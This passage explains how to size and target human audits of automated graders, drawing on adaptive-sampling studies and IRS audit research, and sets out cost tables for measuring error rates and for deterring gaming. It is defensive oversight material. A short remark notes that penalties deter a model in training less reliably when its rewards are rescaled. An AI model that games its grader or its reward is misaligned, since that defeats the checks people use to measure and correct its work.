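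Nobody knows the groups' error rates beforehand. Choi and colleagues describe an audit that starts with ten pilot checks in each group and uses the results to allocate the rest. If all ten verdicts in a group are right, the raw estimate of its standard deviation is zero and the group would get no further checks. They therefore add half an error and half a correct verdict to each group's pilot results before estimating the standard deviation.

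The final estimate also has to treat the two stages separately. It includes the pilot results as observed and uses the second-stage checks to estimate the rest of the group. Pooling all the checks could bias the result, because the pilot results affect how many more checks the group gets.

An adaptive audit applies the same idea to individual decisions. The confidence-sequence method of Gao and colleagues predicts the human verdict on each new item from past checks, then sets the item's chance of selection in proportion to the standard deviation of that verdict. The standard deviation is 0.5 for an item with a 50% chance of a human pass and about 0.1 for one with a 99% chance, so the first should be five times as likely to be checked.

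Every decision must have some chance of being checked, however predictable it looks. Setting a minimum chance also limits how much weight any one check can carry. With a 2% minimum, a check represents at most 50 decisions, while with a 0.1% minimum, one unexpected error could count as 1,000 errors.

On Chatbot Arena, this method needed about 870 human labels, while the best rival needed 1,100. The choice of which items to check may account for only a small part of that saving. When Gao and colleagues changed only the selection rule in a simulation, the adaptive rule needed about 10% fewer labels than checking all items at the same rate. When every method checked items at the same rate, their way of combining human and machine verdicts needed 36% fewer labels than the ordinary prediction-powered approach.

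Their simulation also tested two shortcuts. Checking more of the items on which the automated judges were uncertain was about as efficient as checking uniformly, and checking more of those on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse. The best rule depends on how uncertain the human verdict is, and the automated judges' uncertainty can be a poor predictor of that.

Other estimates of the gain vary. Angelopoulos and colleagues found only a small benefit over a fixed random rate on two of their datasets, partly because the cheap rater's stated uncertainty didn't identify its errors well. Kim calculates that sampling two groups at different rates reduces the number of human ratings by up to 12.9% when the machine is much better on one group (R² of 0.8 against 0.1), but by just over 2% when the gap is moderate (0.6 against 0.3). Unell and colleagues report that, in the best case among seven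 methods, estimates of agreement between a judge and people were 41% more precise than with random sampling.

A simple random sample, or one spread across groups in proportion to their size, is therefore a sensible default. A pilot can show whether the groups differ enough to justify a more complex design.

### Catching errors or counting them

Tax authorities have long faced a conflict between finding cheats and estimating how much cheating there is. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does about 15,000 random audits a year to measure how much tax people fail to report, and separately audits suspicious returns to recover money.

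Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could do both. They used IRS random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew the result of every audit. Each simulated year, a selection method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, then estimated the average underpayment across all of them:

| How the method chose returns | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Scatter of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
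| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| The same, with 10% chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Lottery favouring high predictions | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

Targeting recovered more than three times as much money as random selection and audited fewer honest taxpayers, but its estimate of underpayment was badly biased. The lottery in the last row gave riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weighted the results to correct for this. It removed nearly all of the bias while recovering about as much money as the other targeted methods.

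The lottery's estimate was also the least precise, with a typical error of 31% from bias and scatter combined, compared with 15% for random selection and 10% for the mixture with a 10% random share. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes. More audits reduce scatter predictably, but a prediction model's remaining bias is hard to know without a random sample. Guaranteeing low-risk returns a minimum chance of selection could also reduce the lottery's scatter, at the cost of some revenue.

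The same conflict arises with automated graders. In the running example, 2,000 random checks would find about 234 errors, while 2,000 checks of doubtful decisions would find about 810 but leave the error rate among confident decisions unmeasured. A team might compromise by spending 500 checks on a random sample of all decisions and 1,500 on doubtful ones. This would find about 666 errors, but an estimate of the overall error rate from the 500 random checks alone would have a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

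The same 2,000 checks can give a more precise estimate, but only if the team also draws the 1,500 at random from the doubtful group. It then has about 1,600 random checks of doubtful decisions and 400 of confident ones. Weighting each group's results by the group's size reduces the margin to 1.7 points.

Correcting errors sometimes matters more than counting them. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends people the comparisons where it is least sure whether a judge is right, then uses their answers to revise its estimates for similar comparisons. This is a reasonable way to clean up a dataset, but not to measure the judge's error rate.

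A budget also has to cover the quality of each check. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS adjusts its random audit results for underreporting that examiners miss. The adjustment raises the estimated tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS hadn't analysed why examiners missed so much. A gap that large is a reason to spend on more thorough checks before adding more checks.

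### One budget for measurement and deterrence

Suppose a grader makes 100,000 decisions and each human check costs $5. If the grader is wrong 5% of the time, measuring its error rate to within one percentage point takes 1,793 checks and costs about $9,000. If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain and checkers recognise 80% of the gaming they review, deterring a single act of gaming takes an audit rate of 12.5%, or 12,500 checks, and costs $62,500.

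With ten times as many decisions, the measurement bill rises by about $150 and the deterrence bill rises by $562,500:

| What the team pays for | Audit rate for 100,000 decisions | Cost for 100,000 decisions | Cost for 1,000,000 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring error to within one point | 1.8% | $9,000 | $9,100 |
| Deterring a single act of gaming | 12.5% | $62,500 | $625,000 |
| The same, with perfect detection | 10% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
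| The same, with a loss of 19 times the gain | 6.25% | $31,250 | $312,500 |
| The same, with a loss of 49 times the gain | 2.5% | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| The same, with penalties on whole batches of 100 | 0.14% | $700 | $6,900 |

A team that wants to deter gaming and measure the error rate can use one sample for both. The 12,500 random checks needed for deterrence also measure the error rate to within about 0.4 points. The sample needed for measurement alone rarely deters gaming. It covers 1.8% of decisions, so it deters only people who, if caught, would lose at least 69 times what they stand to gain. With a million decisions, the loss would have to be at least 685 times the gain.

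Larger penalties are the most obvious way to reduce the cost of deterring gaming, where the rules allow them and accusations of gaming are reliable. They work less reliably on a model in training if the training method rescales the rewards.

The cost of deterrence is proportional to the price of a check divided by the chance that it recognises gaming. If a $5 check recognises gaming 80% of the time, a check that always recognises it is worth up to $6.25. If $5 checks recognise only 40% of gaming, deterrence costs $125,000, and a method that recognises 80% would be worth up to $10 per check.

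Penalties on whole batches have the largest effect. In the last row of the table, a source that submits 100 items loses nine times the gain for every item in the batch if checkers catch one gamed item. The audit rate needed to deter gaming then falls below the rate needed for measurement, even with a million decisions, so the measurement sample would be enough for both. Some of the money saved should pay for tracking who submitted what and having a second person confirm every accusation.

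Two other changes can reduce the cost without harsher penalties. The team can fix a weakness in the grader. If this halves the gain from gaming and leaves the loss from getting caught unchanged, the threshold falls to 6.6% and the cost to about $33,000. The team can also limit the deterrent checks to work that the grader passes, which lowers the cost to $38,800 if the grader passes 62.1% of the work. Another 500 checks, on failed work, would add $2,500 and keep the margin for the overall error rate below one percentage point if errors are equally common in passed and failed work.

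### When another check is worth its price

The value of one more check depends on its purpose. For correcting mistakes, it is the chance of finding an error multiplied by the harm that the error would have done. At $5 per check, and assuming that checkers always recognise an error, these are the break-even points in the running example:

| Decisions to check | Chance of an error | Harm per error at which a check pays for itself |
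| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful | 40.5% | $12.35 |
| Any, chosen at random | 11.7% | $42.74 |
| Confident | 4.5% | $111.11 |

If each undetected error does $30 of harm, the team should check all 20,000 doubtful decisions, which would cost $100,000 and prevent about $243,000 of harm. Checking confident decisions to correct errors would lose money, but the team still needs to check a random sample of them to verify that their error rate is 4.5%.

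A check for measurement is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose a team would replace its grader if the error rate were above 6%. If 500 checks put the rate at 2%, with a margin of 1.2 points, further checks are unlikely to change the decision. If they put it at 5%, with a margin of 1.9 points, the true rate could still be above 6%. Expanding the sample to 1,825 checks would cut the margin to about one point for another $6,600, which could be enough to decide. Halving the margin again, to half a point, would cost a further $27,400. A team that decides whether to continue after seeing the results should use a confidence sequence, which needs somewhat more checks.

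In the simple payoff model, checks meant to deter gaming have little effect until the audit rate reaches the threshold, and checks beyond it deter nobody else. The team therefore has to compare the full cost of reaching the threshold with the harm from the gaming it would prevent. At $50 of harm per undetected gamed item, spending $62,500 pays off if it prevents at least 1,250 gamed items, or 1.25% of the batch. If less gaming than that is likely, tolerating it is cheaper. If people have different thresholds, a lower audit rate may deter enough of them to be better value.

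That break-even share stays at 1.25% however many decisions there are. With ten times as many decisions, deterrence costs ten times as much, but it also prevents ten times as much harm if the same share of work would otherwise be gamed.
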